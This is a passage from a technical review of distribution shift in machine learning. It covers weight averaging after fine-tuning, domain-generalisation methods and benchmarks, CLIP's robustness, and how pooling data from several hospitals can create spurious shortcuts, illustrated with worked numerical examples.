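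Later results fit this explanation only in part. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared seven methods over six training domains and found the opposite ranking, with full fine-tuning highest in OOD accuracy at 73 per cent and training only the head lowest at 61. In ImageNet-RIB, the LAION-2B model lost only 2.0 points when just the head was trained, which fits the theory. But it lost 37.1 points when the head was trained first and then the whole model, almost as much as with ordinary fine-tuning. These models already had a trained head, so a poor starting head is unlikely to explain their losses. When Hwang and colleagues froze the layer whose representations changed most, the loss grew from 38.1 to 50.1 points. They conclude that the mechanism is still unclear.

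### Averaging old and new weights

A remedy need not wait for a full explanation. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, proposed WiSE-FT, which averages the weights of a model from before and after fine-tuning:

w = (1 − α) × w(old) + α × w(new), with α between 0 and 1.

They fine-tuned a CLIP model on ImageNet and tested it on ordinary ImageNet and five shifted versions.

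| Model | ImageNet | Average of five shifted versions |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| After fine-tuning | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Average of the two, α = 0.5 | 86.8% | 76.9% |

The averaged model beat both originals on both tests. Averaging works here because one model started from the other, and accuracy stays high along the straight line between their weights. Averaging two networks trained separately from random weights usually gives a useless network.

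Wortsman and colleagues also found that two learning rates gave ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart, but accuracies on shifted images differed by as much as 8 points. Operators who choose training settings by accuracy on ordinary images could therefore pick a much less robust model without noticing.

Averaging doesn't always prevent a loss of robustness. In ImageNet-RIB, it raised the ImageNet model's gain from 1.3 points to 3.6, but only reduced the LAION-2B model's loss from 38.1 points to 21.6. EWC, one of the continual-learning penalties, limited the LAION-2B model's loss to 12.5 points.

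Results on robots are more encouraging. In *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*, Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025) taught a real robot arm to wipe a whiteboard and to put plates in a drying rack, using 50 to 100 demonstrations of each task in a single setting. With new objects, backgrounds and camera views, policies from ordinary fine-tuning methods succeeded on average 30 to 50 per cent of the time, while averaged policies succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time with the plates and nearly 80 per cent with the whiteboard. Averaging helped more when the original model had trained on more data, probably because that model had more robustness to recover.

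They also taught the robot both tasks in sequence, averaging after each one. Because each round of fine-tuning starts from the last averaged model, the formula becomes

w(n) = w(n − 1) + α × (change in weights during round n).

Averaging therefore reduces the size of each update but does not dilute earlier ones. The final policy did better on both tasks, in both familiar and new settings, than one trained on a mixture of new and pretraining data. In these experiments, averaging came closest to remedying OOD forgetting, but the result covers only two tasks, whereas Pi0 learned ten in each suite.

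The operators of the tissue classifier could try averaging without any extra training, but they would still have to choose α. Yadav and colleagues chose it using one altered scene and then tested on others. Similarly, the operators could choose α using images from one hospital outside the training data and measure robustness on images from another.

### An earlier meaning of "out-of-distribution forgetting"

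*Out-of-distribution forgetting* (Guo, Chen and Yu, 2023) uses the phrase in its title differently, for cases where the shift is within the training data of one class. Its networks were trained on altered images and failed on ordinary ones, the reverse of Pi0's failure in altered scenes after training on ordinary ones.

In their main experiment, the researchers trained a network on the ten handwritten digits one at a time. They added a faint four-pixel square to the corner of 90 per cent of the training images of the digit 3, then tested the network on 3s without the square. With a replay method, accuracy on these clean 3s was 97.8 per cent straight after the network learned the digit, close to the 99.3 per cent of a network trained on clean images. By the end of the sequence, it had fallen to 72.2 per cent, compared with 90.2 per cent for the network trained on clean images. With OWM, a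 method that restricts the direction of updates, the final figures were 51.9 and 89.3 per cent respectively.

Guo and colleagues suggest that the network learned to use the square as a sign of a 3. The continual-learning method then protected this shortcut instead of what the network had learned about the digit's shape, which training on later digits overwrote. Adding an eleventh class of random noise at the start of training almost removed the problem, and final accuracy on clean 3s was 85.2 per cent. A method that gives tasks separate parameters was also resistant to the problem.

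The same altered images had a negligible effect when a network trained on all ten digits together, which is some evidence for cumulative retraining. Suppose hospital one's scanner leaves a faint mark on most of its tumour images. A continually updated classifier might recognise unmarked tumours at first but lose that ability after later updates, while one retrained on the whole archive might keep it. However, the experiment used small images and a single class in each task, so it is much simpler than the hospital case.

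### Which old data to replay

Replay kept Pi0's skills in ordinary scenes, the only kind in the replay buffer. Ruiz and colleagues had suspected beforehand that such a buffer might narrow the model's representations. Replaying different old data might therefore protect robustness better.

Pretraining data are one candidate for replay, because they are usually much more varied than the data for any one task. Yadav and colleagues found that mixing them into fine-tuning almost always helped robots on general tasks, but did not always help with altered versions of the new task. In language models, *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that mixing in generic text improved learning of the new material. The gain was equivalent to having 1.87 times as much data for instruction following, 1.49 times for mathematics and 1.09 times for code. *Early Data Exposure Improves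 Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that even 1 per cent of general text improved the trade-off between fine-tuning a small language model and retaining its earlier abilities. However, "robustness" in that title means resistance to later training, and neither paper shows that replay helps with shifted inputs.

In the TiC-CLIP experiments, keeping the old web images raised accuracy on altered versions of ImageNet, though by slightly less than on ordinary ImageNet. The old images may have helped because they were far more varied than the data in Pi0's buffer, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

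Another option is to store examples of old tasks under varied conditions. For the tissue classifier, this would mean keeping images with unusual stains and from different scanners at each hospital, instead of a random sample. A fair test would compare a varied buffer with an ordinary one of the same size, and keep at least one kind of change out of training. Otherwise, a good result might only mean that the model does well under conditions it was trained on. Pi0's similar failures under all seven kinds of change give some hope that training on one would help with others, but none of these experiments compared varied and ordinary buffers.

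## Domain generalisation from several training domains

Replay can preserve a model's accuracy on old data, but the argument for accumulating data also depends on old data helping the model in new domains. The third premise, diversity, is that training on data from more domains pushes a model towards rules that work in unseen ones. Domain generalisation research tests this premise most directly.

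### The formal problem

In domain generalisation, a developer has labelled data from M domains and wants a model with a low error on another domain, whose distribution differs from all M, without using any data from it. Let err(e) be a model's expected error on domain e. The table compares domain generalisation with two related problems, using the example of a tissue classifier trained on data from five hospitals.

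| Problem | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Domain generalisation | Labelled images from hospitals one to five | Hospital six |
| Domain adaptation | The same, plus unlabelled images from hospital six | Hospital six |
| Continual learning | Labelled images from hospitals one to five, in sequence | Hospitals one to five |

Domain adaptation is easier than domain generalisation because developers have unlabelled images from the new hospital, which show the effects of its scanner and stain. In domain generalisation they have no such images, so they have to assume that something stays the same between the training domains and the new one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) stress in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* that nobody can test this assumption in advance.

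Researchers also differ on what counts as success. The square-root result in the first section concerns average error over all the domains that might come up. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) instead want to minimise the largest err(e) over every possible domain, including unrecorded ones. This is much harder because a model could do well at nearly every new hospital and still fail badly at one.

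### Why more domains should help

Leng, Tang and Bian (2022), in *Diversity Boosted Learning for Domain Generalization with Large Number of Domains*, describe the argument for diversity as a process of elimination. The candidates are all the rules that are accurate on every domain seen so far. A rule based on what a tumour looks like remains a candidate whichever hospital is added next, but a shortcut is eliminated once a domain is added where it fails. Each new domain can therefore reduce the number of candidates, but one that closely resembles the earlier domains eliminates very few.

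An example from Arjovsky and colleagues makes it possible to measure the effect. A model has to predict y from two inputs, where

y = x1 + noise with variance s, and x2 = y + noise with variance v.

The variance of x1 is also s. For instance, y could be the severity of a disease, x1 its cause, and x2 a reading from an instrument that is noisier at some hospitals than at others. In the two training domains, s is 10 and 20 respectively, and v is 1 in both. The reading is almost a copy of y, so ERM relies on it heavily. The table adds a third domain to the original example and gives the average squared error in new domains where s is 15.

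| Training data | Weight on x1 | Weight on x2 | Error if v = 1 | Error if v = 100 | Error if v = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two original domains | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.9 | 88 | 352 |
| Plus a similar domain (s = 15, v = 1) | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.9 | 88 | 352 |
| Plus a different domain (s = 15, v = 100) | 0.69 | 0.31 | 7.3 | 17 | 45 |
| Causal rule, x1 alone | 1 | 0 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Adding the similar domain has no effect, however many examples it supplies. Adding the different domain cuts the error at v = 100 from 88 to 17, but training now includes that condition. At v = 400, outside the training range, the error is still three times that of the causal rule. The ERM predictor relies less on the instrument than before, but still uses it. The added robustness also comes with a higher error when the instrument is good, up from 0.9 to 7.3.

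A second theoretical result in Wang and colleagues' survey makes the same distinction between covering new conditions and extrapolating to them. It bounds the error on one particular new domain, assuming that the correct label for any given image is the same everywhere. The bound grows with the distance between the new domain's images and the nearest mixture of the training domains. If hospital six's images look like a blend of those from hospitals two and four, this distance is small. If hospital six has a scanner unlike any of the others, the distance can stay large however many hospitals are in the archive. (The bound also includes the largest distance between any two mixtures, so more varied training data do not always improve it.)

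Elimination also fails when every domain shares the same shortcut. Leng and colleagues imagine a classifier for cats and lions in which the domain is the background. Most cats are silvery white and all the lions are tan, so a rule based on colour works on any background but fails on a golden cat. The researchers drew small training batches from 12 such examples in several ways and checked how often each shortcut gave the right answer.

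| How they chose the batches | Background rule correct | Colour rule correct |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 68% | 86% |
| For varied backgrounds | 50% | 85% |
| For varied animals | 66% | 77% |
| For both | 49% | 78% |

Varying the backgrounds reduced the background rule's accuracy to chance but barely changed the colour rule's accuracy. Similarly, if pathologists at all ten hospitals circled tumours in ink before scanning the slides, a classifier could learn to look for ink, and adding data from an eleventh hospital with the same habit would not correct this.

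### What four methods minimise

ERM ignores which domain each image came from. The other three methods below use that information.

| Method | What training minimises | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | The average of err(e) | New data resemble the training mixture |
| Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) | The largest err(e) | New data are some mixture of the training groups |
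| CORAL | The average of err(e), plus a penalty on differences between domains in the statistics of their features | Useful features have similar statistics in every domain |
| Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) | The average of err(e), using only features for which one classifier is the best in every domain | Some features have the same relationship to the label in every domain |

Group DRO suits a new hospital that has a different mix of familiar cases. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) tested it on recognising blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men. With standard settings, ERM and group DRO both scored about 95 per cent on average and 41.1 per cent on the worst group. Both networks fitted the training images almost perfectly, so group DRO had hardly any training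 error to reduce in any group. With a much stronger penalty on large weights, group DRO reached 86.7 per cent on the worst group and ERM only 37.8. However, blond men appeared in the training data, so this is evidence about rare cases, not unseen domains. In the example with x1 and x2, group DRO trained on the original two domains would put a weight of 0.95 on the instrument, slightly more than ERM does, because the instrument helps most in the domain with the larger error.

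CORAL's penalty for two domains is

(1/4d²) × the sum of squared differences between the entries of C1 and C2,

where C1 and C2 are the covariance matrices of the network's d features in each domain. *Deep CORAL* (2016) defines it for a labelled training domain and an unlabelled target, which makes it a method for domain adaptation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz apply it between training domains instead, and also match the average of each feature. As *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) acknowledges, matching covariances can miss more complex differences.

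Alignment can also remove real information. In the example, the cause x1 has a variance of 10 in one domain and 20 in the other. Every weighted sum of x1 and x2 also varies more in the second domain, so perfect alignment would leave the model with no linear feature. The tissue classifier would have a milder version of this problem if one hospital treated more advanced cancers than the others.

IRM handles the example correctly. When a model can use both inputs, the best weights are (0.09, 0.91) in one domain and (0.05, 0.95) in the other, so no single classifier is best in both. With x1 alone, the best weight is 1 in both domains. IRM therefore discards the instrument, although this raises the average training error from 0.94 to 15.

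The exact version of IRM is hard to compute for a neural network, so Arjovsky and colleagues also give a practical version. It multiplies the model's output by a number w, fixed at 1, and adds to the training loss λ times the squared gradient of err(e) with respect to w in each domain. If rescaling the output would reduce the error at one hospital, the gradient there is not zero and the penalty is positive. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) found that a practical form of IRM can fail even when the training domains are representative, because its criterion for invariance differs from the intended one.

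### How many domains IRM needs

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, show that even the exact version of IRM needs many training domains. Their model has invariant features, whose relationship to the label is the same in every domain, and d environmental features, whose relationship to the label varies between domains. If the features combine linearly to produce the input and each domain has unlimited data, IRM is certain to find the best invariant rule only when there are more than d training domains. With d or fewer, a rule that also uses environmental features satisfies IRM's condition and has a lower training error.

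Suppose the tissue images have two environmental features, brightness and stain strength, each with a variance of 1. For tumours, their averages are (2, 1) at hospital one and (1, 2) at hospital two. Healthy tissue has the same averages with the signs reversed. The sum of the two features averages 3 for tumours at both hospitals, so the same classifier on the sum is optimal at both, and IRM accepts it. At a new hospital where the tumour averages are (−1, −2), that classifier would be wrong most of the time. Adding a third training hospital with tumour averages of (2, 2) would solve the problem. The sum would average 4 there, and no other weighting of the features gives the same average at all three hospitals, so IRM would have to drop both features.

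Real images probably have far more than two environmental features, and ten hospitals would be enough for at most nine. Even that guarantee no longer holds when the features combine in non-linear ways. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a model that looks almost perfectly invariant on the training domains but behaves like ERM on any domain sufficiently far from them. If the correlation between the environmental features and the label reverses in such a domain, the model is almost always wrong. Training domains that cover the whole range of conditions would prevent this, but then ERM should work too.

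This makes the diversity premise weaker than it appears from the elimination argument. Data from each hospital rules out some shortcuts, but there may be so many possible shortcuts that many remain after training on ten hospitals.

### DomainBed and WILDS

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of methods for domain generalisation, but differences in networks, datasets and tuning made their results hard to compare. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to test nine of them under the same conditions. It has seven image datasets, including one of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of objects, and another of pictures from wildlife cameras in different places. For each dataset, they held out each domain in turn and trained on the rest. They tried 20 random choices of settings for each method and ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

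They also compared choosing the final settings by accuracy on held-back images from the training domains, on a training domain left out for this purpose, and on the test domain itself. The last is cheating, but it gives a rough idea of how much a better selection method might improve accuracy. The table gives average accuracy on the test domains.

| Method | Chosen on training domains | Chosen on a left-out training domain | Chosen on the test domain |
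|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |

None of the other eight methods beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the three procedures. ERM also beat the best published averages on the four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made that comparison. They attribute this to a larger network, random changes to the training images and careful tuning, all of which are standard ways to improve accuracy on ID data.

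IRM had one clear success, on handwritten digits whose colour predicts the label to a different degree in each domain. It scored 70.2 per cent there, compared with 58.5 for ERM, but only when the researchers chose the settings using the test domain. When they used the training domains instead, both methods scored about 52 per cent. A hospital network would have to choose settings using its training domains, because it has no labelled images from hospital six.

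DomainBed compares methods for training on several domains. It always trains on all but one of them, so it does not measure whether training on five domains is better than training on two. Its results suggest that specialised objectives benefited little more from the available diversity than ERM did, but they are not evidence that diversity does not help.

WILDS, which appeared the same year, tested methods in settings closer to real use. DomainBed's datasets have at most six domains each, and some of the differences between domains are artificial. Leng and colleagues note that some WILDS datasets have thousands of domains, and that one collection of molecules has more than 100,000. WILDS reported that models trained with ERM performed much worse OOD than ID, and that methods such as CORAL, IRM and group DRO did not close the gap. Leng and colleagues later improved two other methods on three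 datasets, including the wildlife-camera dataset from WILDS, by training on a deliberately varied selection of domains and images. This is some evidence that the choice of domains matters as well as their number.

### Why CLIP is robust

The best evidence that diverse training data helps came from outside domain generalisation research, when CLIP models turned out to be unusually robust. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) investigated why in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. CLIP differed from earlier models in the size of its training set, the variety of its images, its training objective, and its use of captions in training and text prompts at test time.

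A more accurate model usually does better on shifted images too, so they measured effective robustness, which removes this effect:

effective robustness = accuracy on shifted images − the accuracy expected from a standard model with the same score on ordinary images.

For example, most ImageNet models score about 12 points lower on a newer version of the ImageNet test. If models that score 75 per cent on the original test usually score 63 per cent on the newer one, a model that scores 75 per cent on the original and 69 per cent on the newer one has an effective robustness of 6 points.

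To isolate the effect of language, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. A model trained on the images with this text was about as robust as one trained on the same images with ordinary class labels. In a second experiment, on 15 million Flickr images, a model trained without a language component performed about as well as CLIP. Earlier work had shown that training on a random subset of the same data lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. Only a change in the training distribution produced large gains.

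But a varied training collection may help either by teaching a model rules that carry over to new kinds of image, as the diversity premise requires, or simply by containing the kinds of image in the test. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) separated these two effects for renditions, such as sketches, paintings and clip art. The researchers labelled 19,000 images from a large web collection by hand and trained classifiers to sort the rest. At least 7.9 per cent of the collection, or 16 million images, were renditions, compared with at least 0.4 per cent of ImageNet.

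They then trained CLIP on 57 million natural images with the renditions removed, and it did much worse on sketches and other renditions. An earlier study had removed only near-duplicates of the test images and found that CLIP still did well, but at least 6.4 per cent of the images left in its training set were renditions. CLIP's robustness to sketches therefore came largely from having seen sketches in training rather than from extrapolation. Training on one kind of image did produce some generalisation to the other, so the diversity premise is partly right here.

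### Re-testing with pretrained models

The same problem affects DomainBed when researchers start from a model like CLIP, because pretraining may already have covered the "unseen" domain. Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, tried to remove some of that knowledge. They trained CLIP until its image encoder could no longer tell random noise from pictures in DomainNet, one of DomainBed's datasets. At the same time, they continued ordinary training on 595,000 captioned images to protect its other abilities. Average accuracy on 33 other datasets fell to 45.5 per cent, compared with 49.7 per cent for a model that received only the ordinary training.

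They then fine-tuned the altered model on ImageNet. WiSE-FT, the method from the previous section that averages old and new weights, raised accuracy on ordinary ImageNet from 48.8 to 72.9 per cent but lowered it on artistic renditions from 52.7 to 43.0. In its original tests, with CLIP's knowledge intact, averaging had improved accuracy on shifted images. The difference suggests that such methods work partly by preserving knowledge from pretraining. The unlearning was crude, though, and may also have damaged useful features.

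Son and colleagues also generated 4,096 images in 512 artistic styles. Training CLIP to recognise the styles barely changed its average accuracy on the 33 datasets, from 49.0 to 49.1 per cent. Adding a penalty that kept information about style out of the classification raised it to 50.8, and their full method reached 52.1. The extra variety helped only when training used it to separate style from content. However, the images had no class labels, so ordinary training could not have used them.

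Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (*Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, 2024) re-ran experiments on five DomainBed datasets with a CLIP model pretrained on 400 million images. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how closely CLIP's representations of each test image and its correct label matched. They removed the images with extreme scores, many of which were mislabelled or contained the answer in writing, and split the rest into well-aligned and poorly aligned groups. The table gives average accuracy on the hidden domains.

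| Method | Well aligned | Poorly aligned | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0% | 48.1% | 71.5% |
| ERM | 71.1% | 47.0% | 65.5% |
| CORAL | 70.6% | 45.8% | 65.0% |
| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% | 78.1% |
| Training that includes the test domain | 91.0% | 75.8% | 86.8% |

As in DomainBed, CORAL does no better than ERM here, but CLIPood beats ERM by almost 13 points. CLIPood keeps the model close to its pretrained version by averaging weights and limiting changes in its outputs. Fine-tuning with ERM on several domains left the model six points worse on a new domain than it was before fine-tuning.

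The gap between well-aligned and poorly aligned images suggests that fine-tuning mostly preserves what pretraining already provided. Some of the gap also reflects difficulty, since poorly aligned images often show a small object in a busy scene, and even a model trained on the test domain does worse on them. Having a similar-looking image in the pretraining data predicted success only weakly, so coverage alone doesn't guarantee that a model has learned the right label.

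The wildlife camera dataset is the closest of these to the tissue classifier's situation, because its images are specialised and the task stays the same while the location changes. CLIP scored 33.2 per cent on it without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the other locations raised this to 39.0 per cent with ERM and 58.5 per cent with CLIPood, so labelled data from several domains helped where pretraining was weak. But a model also trained on images from the test location scored 92.4 per cent.

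## When additional data lowers accuracy on new domains

Labelled data from other locations helped with the wildlife cameras, but adding sources does not always help. Pooling data can create a spurious correlation that none of the sources contains on its own. It can also make a model fit conditions unlike those in which people will use it.

### How pooling creates a shortcut

Suppose hospitals A and B contribute equal numbers of chest scans. The disease affects 10 per cent of A's patients and 80 per cent of B's, and each hospital's scanner leaves its own faint mark on every image. Within either hospital, the mark does not help predict disease, because every scan has it. In the pooled data, a rule that uses only the mark, labelling A's scans "healthy" and B's "diseased", is right for 90 per cent of A's scans and 80 per cent of B's, or 85 per cent overall. At a third hospital with A's scanner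 and a prevalence of 80 per cent, the same rule labels every scan "healthy" and is right only 20 per cent of the time.

A model trained only on data from hospital A could do equally badly at the third hospital by classifying every patient as healthy. But to distinguish between A's patients, it has to use parts of the image other than the mark. In the pooled data, classifying every patient as healthy is only 55 per cent accurate, whereas using the mark alone is 85 per cent accurate.

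The mark can also mislead a model that reads the lungs correctly. Suppose a shadow is five times as common in diseased patients as in healthy ones. By Bayes' rule, a patient with the shadow has a 36 per cent chance of disease at hospital A and 95 per cent at B or the third hospital. A model that is well calibrated on the pooled data would recognise A's scanner at the third hospital and predict 36 per cent, whereas a model that ignored the mark would predict 80 per cent.

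### Pneumonia at a third hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied this problem with real X-rays. They trained networks on images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2 per cent showed pneumonia, and Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2 per cent did. They tested the networks on images from a third hospital system, in Indiana. They measured AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

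A network trained to detect pneumonia on images from both Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on a mixture of new images from the two hospitals. But ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate gave 0.861. The network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone, about the same as networks trained at each hospital separately. Most of the apparent benefit of pooling therefore came from telling the hospitals apart.

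To isolate the effect, the researchers built five training sets, all with 10,000 patients per hospital and the same overall pneumonia rate. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC on both hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
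| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more the two hospitals differed, the higher the network scored on their patients and the lower it scored on Indiana's. However, only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the scores there are imprecise, and the confidence intervals for the five networks overlap.

The network trained on all the available data scored 0.815 in Indiana, compared with 0.725 for training on NIH alone and 0.756 for Mount Sinai alone, even though its training data had an even larger relative difference in pneumonia rates than the 9-to-1 sets. It was trained on several times as many images as the five constructed sets, which may have outweighed the harm from the shortcut. The intervals for these three scores overlap too.

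A single hospital can also contain several domains. A network correctly classified every Mount Sinai X-ray in the test set as inpatient or emergency-department. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and their pneumonia rates were 41 per cent for inpatients and 33 per cent for emergency patients.

### How often a second hospital hurts

Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, looked for the same effect in four public chest X-ray collections of about 100,000 to 243,000 images each. For each of nine diagnostic labels, they started with one collection and added one of the other three, trying every combination, which gave 108 cases. They divided the test images into four groups, with and without the disease at each of the two hospitals, and recorded accuracy in the worst group. Average accuracy can hide a model's failure on a small group, such as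 the few patients with pneumonia at one hospital.

Adding data from the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 cases, or 43 per cent. When the researchers kept the total number of training images the same, the figure rose to 51 per cent, so some of the benefit of a second hospital comes from having more images. The test images came from the same two hospitals, which should have favoured the model trained on both. Pooling data can therefore lower worst-group accuracy even at hospitals in the training data, but the study did not test the models on images from a third.

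Some of this harm could occur simply because adding a hospital with little disease makes a model less likely to predict disease anywhere, which lowers accuracy on diseased patients at both hospitals. But in 37 of the 47 harmful cases, accuracy rose in the groups where predicting disease from the hospital would give the right answer and fell in those where it would give the wrong one. Information about the hospital was also easy to detect, since a network given a patch of eight by eight pixels could tell two of the collections from the other two with 99.6 per cent accuracy.

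Adding data from a second hospital nearly always helped with detecting an enlarged heart but often hurt with pneumonia, perhaps because pneumonia is harder to see and the shortcut is therefore more useful. Median worst-group accuracy was low for both, at 36 per cent for an enlarged heart and 16 per cent for pneumonia.

### Balancing the sources

If the disease is equally common at every hospital in the training data, knowing the hospital no longer helps to predict it. Compton and colleagues equalized prevalence by discarding healthy patients' images from the hospital with less disease. Suppose hospitals A and B each supply 1,000 scans, with a prevalence of 10 per cent at A and 80 per cent at B. Matching B's prevalence means keeping all 100 of A's diseased patients but only 25 of its 900 healthy ones. A mark that identifies the hospital then no longer helps to predict disease, but the training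 set loses 875 of A's 1,000 scans.

In the 47 cases where adding data from a second hospital had lowered accuracy, balancing improved worst-group accuracy 45 times, and in 33 of those the model trained on the balanced pair also outperformed the one trained on a single hospital. But in the 61 cases where the second hospital's data had helped, balancing lowered accuracy 26 times, probably because it discarded useful images. Balancing worked best when the two hospitals had very different rates of disease.

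Balancing can fail even when it doesn't require discarding data. Suppose a blurred patch can come either from disease or from a fault in B's scanner. A model can then interpret the patch more accurately if it identifies the scanner, even if the disease is equally common at both hospitals. Training may therefore still teach the model to recognise the hospital, and what it learns may not apply to a third scanner.

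Developers can also keep all of A's scans and reweight the images, but this may have little effect if the network fits every training image, as happened with group DRO under standard settings.

### Variety within sources and overlap between them

A similar problem occurs in robotics on a much larger scale. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, examined a collection of over a million robot recordings from many separately collected datasets. Three models trained on this collection were told to put a spoon on a towel, but all three tried to pick up a Coke can, a task from a different part of the collection. They appeared to rely on the scene's appearance rather than the instruction.

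The researchers calculate how strongly an irrelevant feature, such as the camera's viewpoint, is linked to the task. For two datasets of equal size with no viewpoints or tasks in common, the link is

4 / (C + 4),

where C is the total variety within the two datasets, measured as entropy in bits. If each has one viewpoint and one task, C is 0 and the link is 1, so the viewpoint reveals the task completely. If each has four equally common viewpoints and four equally common tasks, all independent of one another, C is 8 and the link falls to one third. Variety within each dataset therefore weakens the link but cannot remove it, because the viewpoint still reveals which dataset a recording came from. The link disappears only if both datasets cover the same viewpoints or the same tasks in the same proportions.

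Xing and colleagues tested this with the robot-control model Pi0. They trained it to handle one object seen from one camera and a second object seen from another, then swapped the cameras. Its success rate after the swap was 20 per cent. Adding recordings of a third object from both cameras to the training data raised the rate to 75 per cent, even though the original two objects still appeared from only one camera each. Adding artificial images of each original object from the other viewpoint instead raised it to 55 per cent.

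Adding viewpoints to the training data made another robot model worse when each task had its own viewpoints. In simulation, the researchers increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten, and success on new combinations of task and viewpoint fell to zero because every viewpoint now identified a task.

The operators of the tissue classifier could create overlap by scanning some of each hospital's slides on the other hospitals' scanners. This would separate the scanner's effect from that of the disease, though differences in staining would remain.

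### Bias and variance

Extra data can also do harm without creating a shortcut. In *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data*, De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2022) train a model on n examples from the target domain, where it has to do well, and m examples from another domain. They call the m examples OOD, although these are training data rather than test data. As m grows, the error on the target domain can fall at first and then rise.

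Their simplest model separates two classes using one measurement. In the target domain, its average is −μ for one class and μ for the other, with standard deviation σ, so the best threshold is 0. In the added data, both averages are higher by Δ, so the best threshold there is Δ. The learner treats all the data alike and puts its threshold halfway between the two class averages. If both classes are equally common, then

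expected threshold = mΔ / (n + m),

variance of the threshold = σ² / (n + m).

The expected squared distance from the best threshold is the squared bias plus the variance:

(mΔ / (n + m))² + σ² / (n + m).

The added data reduce the second term by making the estimate more precise, but increase the first by pulling the estimate towards the wrong domain. The table uses n = 100, σ = 10 and Δ = 1.6.

| Added examples | Squared bias | Variance | Total |
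|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 24 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 1.14 | 0.33 | 1.47 |

The added examples help as long as their share of the data is below σ²/(nΔ²), which is 39 per cent here, and the error is lowest at half that share. If the shift is below about 0.7 here, adding more always helps. With 1,000 target examples instead of 100, the added data start to hurt at about 41 examples rather than about 64, because the target data already give a precise threshold.

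These changes have little effect on classification in this example. The two classes overlap so much that about 31 per cent of cases are misclassified regardless, and the error rate changes by less than a tenth of a percentage point across the table.

The effect was much larger in neural networks. With 100 ordinary photographs of birds and cats as the target data, adding slightly rotated photographs steadily reduced the error. With rotations of 60 or 135 degrees, adding many photographs gave a higher error than adding fewer. Adding sketches to a small set of photographs also reduced the error at first and then raised it. In tests on another pair of image tasks, random changes to the training images, pretraining and careful tuning did not prevent the later rise in error. But adding ImageNet photographs to CIFAR-10 caused no such rise, because the two collections are similar enough.

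### Weighting the added data

A learner that knows which examples came from elsewhere can give them less weight. If the added data receive a share w of the total weight, the squared error of the threshold becomes

w²Δ² + σ² × ((1 − w)²/n + w²/m),

which is lowest when

w = (σ²/n) / (σ²/n + σ²/m + Δ²).

With 200 added examples, the error is lowest when they get about 25 per cent of the total weight, rather than the 67 per cent they get when every example counts equally. This change reduces the error from 1.47 to 0.75, compared with 1.00 when no data is added. With the best weight, more data from the other domain never increases the error, but even an unlimited amount would not reduce it below 0.72.

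In De Silva and colleagues' neural networks, the best weight on the target data was often close to 1 but never exactly 1, so even very different images helped somewhat. The method requires knowing which examples belong to the target domain and having extra target images to choose the weight with. Both conditions hold for hospital five, but not for hospital six.

The same model suggests what to expect at hospital six on average. Suppose each hospital's best threshold differs from a common average by an independent random amount with variance τ², and M hospitals supply N images in equal shares. The expected squared error at a new hospital is then

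τ² + τ²/M + σ²/N.

More images reduce the last term and more hospitals reduce the middle one, but neither affects the first, which comes from the new hospital's peculiarities. Adding another hospital's data therefore helps on average but can hurt at a particular new hospital. This model includes no marks that identify a hospital, so it leaves out the harm from shortcuts based on them.

### Similar or varied sources

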